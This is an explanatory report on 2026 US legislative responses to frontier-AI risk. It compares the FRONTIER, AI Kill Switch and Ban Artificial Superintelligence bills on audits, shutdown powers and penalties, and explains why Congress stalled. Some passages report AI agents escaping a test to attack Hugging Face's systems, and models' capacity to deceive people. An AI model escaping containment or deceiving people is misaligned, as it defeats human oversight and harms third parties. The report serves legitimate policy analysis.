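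The FRONTIER Act is older still. Its sponsors developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had published that act in June as a draft that Mollenkamp describes as 269 pages long. Before OpenAI's announcement, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had also proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing.

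The attack therefore gave these legislators an audience for ideas they already had. If they had not had drafts ready, writing them would have taken weeks or months, and news coverage might have shifted to other subjects by then. Wasil had faced this problem in 2023, when he had no draft to offer.

Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had said in 2024 that being scared of frontier models wasn't enough reason for him to legislate. Judging by the date on his bill, the public news of the attack probably wasn't what changed his mind. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes an August interview in which he said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year.

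### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Their statements supported what ControlAI's briefers had been telling British parliamentarians about insiders' worries, and came while Congress was paying attention.

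Dozens of members of Congress responded within days. Most were Democrats, though Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan special committee. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Hinton gave a closed briefing that month.

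The warning put some legislators off. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. García Martínez suspected that members who thought this would be too polite to tell her. The Democrat is only one legislator, but the reaction shows that blunt warnings can damage the credibility of the people who give them. The same Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save the legislator's staff from studying the subject.

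### Comparing the proposals

By the end of September, legislators could choose from three detailed bills. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had followed the two House bills with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
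| Threshold | 10^26 operations | $100 million of computing | 10^25 operations |
| Supervisor | A new official in the Commerce Department | The Department of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Outside checks | Annual audits, and licensed assessors for the biggest developers | Government checks that companies obey a shutdown order | Government review of plans and models |
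| Strongest power | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Shut a model down after an incident | Pause advanced AI, refuse releases and ban superintelligence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

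The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Everyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the past three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. A developer with $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of such spending must also pay a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

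A company needs a framework and an auditor only if its revenue and spending are both high enough, so one that spent billions on a model but sold nothing would need neither. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same weakness.

The bill handles incidents better than New York's law does. A developer would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill's definitions don't make clear what counts as a loss of control, and the developer would initially decide whether one had happened. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June might have decided that there had been no loss of control.

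The licensed organisations have to apply an unusual test, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody yet knows how to tell a 2% chance of such a disaster from a 6% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. The test also lets gains to a company and its customers offset a danger to people who never agreed to it.

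Developers would choose and pay their assessors, but the assessors would have some protection from them. Assessors would have to report at least every six months, and each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate solution. Hadfield and Clark proposed something similar for private regulators.

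The under secretary of commerce in charge could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it as training methods improve.

### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could stop work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

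This goes further than California's SB 1047, under which the state would have had to ask a court. But the Hugging Face attack by itself probably wouldn't have met the test, because it injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The Secretary would have had to conclude that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

The Secretary also works for the president and would choose the new under secretary, so the Senate wouldn't vote on the appointment. A president who opposed regulation could leave the emergency power unused and appoint someone who would write weak rules.

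### Shutdowns under the Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to shut these systems down, cut off particular users and report incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

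The bill defines an "incident" to include any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That could cover a shopping assistant that tries to get its user to spend more. The bill excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so the company could argue that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't an incident. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they were inside another company's computers. The European Commission has had to make much the same argument about the EU's AI Act.

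The penalty may also be too low. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If a single model brought in half that, the company would lose about $27 million in sales each day it obeyed a shutdown order, but would be fined at most $20 million each day it didn't. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, so open defiance would still be risky. Under the FRONTIER Act, deliberately ignoring an emergency order would be a crime.

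Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that legislators will ask how recent cuts to the agency's staff and budget have weakened its ability to detect and respond to AI-enabled attacks. An agency struggling with such attacks may find it hard to judge within hours whether to switch off a system that millions of people use.

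Congress would need to reconcile the two bills before passing both. According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe, which would remove some of the power the Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Casar would also stop the development of advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The permanent part of the bill therefore includes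 a licensing system like the one Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023.

The Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, like the larger one in the earlier example, would exceed the bill's threshold but would need more than eight times as much computing to reach the FRONTIER Act's.

The biggest problem with Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may be its definition of superintelligence. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could easily be modified to do so. A system could meet this definition and still be under human control. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor might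 quote him to argue that the definition covers Astra.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive people, which Apollo Research had already seen in models in 2024. Read strictly, the bill could forbid models that people use every day, although Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI. The department could presumably narrow these definitions in its rules, but it would have to write the rules while the companies waited to resume work.

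People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to The Daily Wire. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

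### What the companies wanted

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), it was also the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical, and critics said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Senators were discussing a duty to test models for catastrophic dangers and report the results, according to eNCA. They had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear who would be covered or what would happen to a company whose model failed.

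A law that required companies to run their own tests and report the results would satisfy OpenAI's request for a national rule, but it would still let each company decide whether to release its model. If Altman still opposes government approval before release, as he did in 2025, he could accept most of the FRONTIER Act but not the Sanders-Casar bill.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei instead asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations, to coordinate how quickly they make models more capable, and to support cooperation between countries. Altman and Musk agreed within hours that the pace should slow. Coordination would deal with the race more directly than an audit, since no company would have to slow down alone. But Amodei's evaluators couldn't stop a release, while the bills would let both the Commerce Secretary and the new department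 do so. Rivals who agreed to slow down might also break antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown may need help from Congress.

### Why Congress didn't act in 2026

President Trump was the most important obstacle. His June order, Executive Order 14409, set up only voluntary reviews of new models. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. Most Republicans in Congress had little reason to defy him just before an election over a bill he would probably veto.

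Trump's main argument was that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins altogether. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that the United States would lose to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. This is a serious objection to the pause that Sanders and Casar want, because a pause in the United States would not slow Chinese developers. In response, Sanders and Casar propose that the new department and the State Department seek international agreements banning superintelligence. But American developers would stop first, and China might not agree. The objection is much weaker against the Kill Switch Act, since making sure a model can be turned off would slow its developer very little.

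Some members instead cited China as a reason for safety rules. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wanted an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". The United States would have trouble asking to inspect Chinese laboratories if it had no right to inspect its own.

When Coxon's warning appeared, the House had only four days left in session before the election, and Johnson used some of that time for a bill about data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as an issue for 2027. That made sense if they expected to win, but it somewhat reduced the pressure on the sitting Congress.

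Committees also divide up the subject. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Other committees handle national security, jobs and consumer protection. A special committee could bring these subjects together, but some members worried that it would take work from existing committees, whose chairs have spent years reaching their posts.

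It is hard to say how much any one of these obstacles mattered. With a willing president, Congress might have found the time and sorted out the committees, as it does for laws its leaders badly want. But the committee problem and the argument about China will outlast Trump.

### Which risk comes first

By September the public was worried too. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI. In October a Reuters poll found that most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

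These polls give legislators good reason to act on AI, but they don't show what voters want done. Somebody who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about losing a job, about a child using a chatbot or about human extinction. The midterm exit poll, which combined AI with data centres, has the same problem. Ballot measures are clearer evidence of what voters would support. Voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

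Congress has moved fastest on data centres too. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would also protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. The vote did not pass the bill, but 73 is more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto. Schumer has also named electricity costs as a priority for 2027. Legislators can show voters an electricity bill, but voters would never see most of what a successful law on loss of control prevented.

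Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China also have broad support. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, want them in the annual defence bill. Support grew after a scandal in November over Chinese access to chips made by Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. The restrictions could slow Chinese developers but would place no safety duties on American ones.

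### The position in December 2026

The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Schumer, whom Democratic senators re-elected as their leader on 1 December, is expected to run the Senate. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their unfinished bills.

Lieu plans to push for his Kill Switch Act. Trahan, who is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems. She also plans a bill to make clear that companies can be liable when their systems cause harm. Khanna, who supports the Sanders-Casar bill, is reportedly preparing one of his own that would prohibit AI capable of improving itself until safeguards are in place. Employees who released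 unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members, plans to help write such bills. Moran is one of its three leaders. The caucus also intends to find out what went wrong in AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Zelizer found that legislators often follow colleagues they are close to, so the caucus may persuade wavering members better than another outside expert could. But it has only just started, and legislators still disagree about which ideas belong in a final law and whether to create a special committee.

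Even a united Democratic Party couldn't make a law alone without Trump's signature. With every member present, a two-thirds override would also need the votes of 31 House Republicans, about 18% of them, and 11 Senate Republicans, a quarter of them. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors were Republicans. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from the two parties, a respectable start but far short of the support needed for an override.

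Attaching an AI measure to a bill that must pass would put more pressure on the president, because he would have to veto the whole bill, such as the defence budget, to stop it. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks an AI law is more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The summer of 2026 was already a crisis of sorts and didn't produce a law, so passing one may take an incident that visibly harms many Americans.

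Democrats could also write a bill that Trump might sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests matching their proposals to the White House's framework of March 2026, which covers subjects including children's safety, electricity costs and intellectual property. Such a law might well pass, but unless Democrats added more, frontier developers would still be judging the safety of their own models.

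The new majority can hold hearings without the president's agreement. In October Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the Science Committee, and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking them to describe their security practices and report cases of their AI doing things its designers didn't intend. The companies were free to ignore the letter, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and question executives under oath, as Casar wants. They may still have trouble getting complete answers, if Bonta is right that OpenAI responded to California's subpoenas with blog posts.
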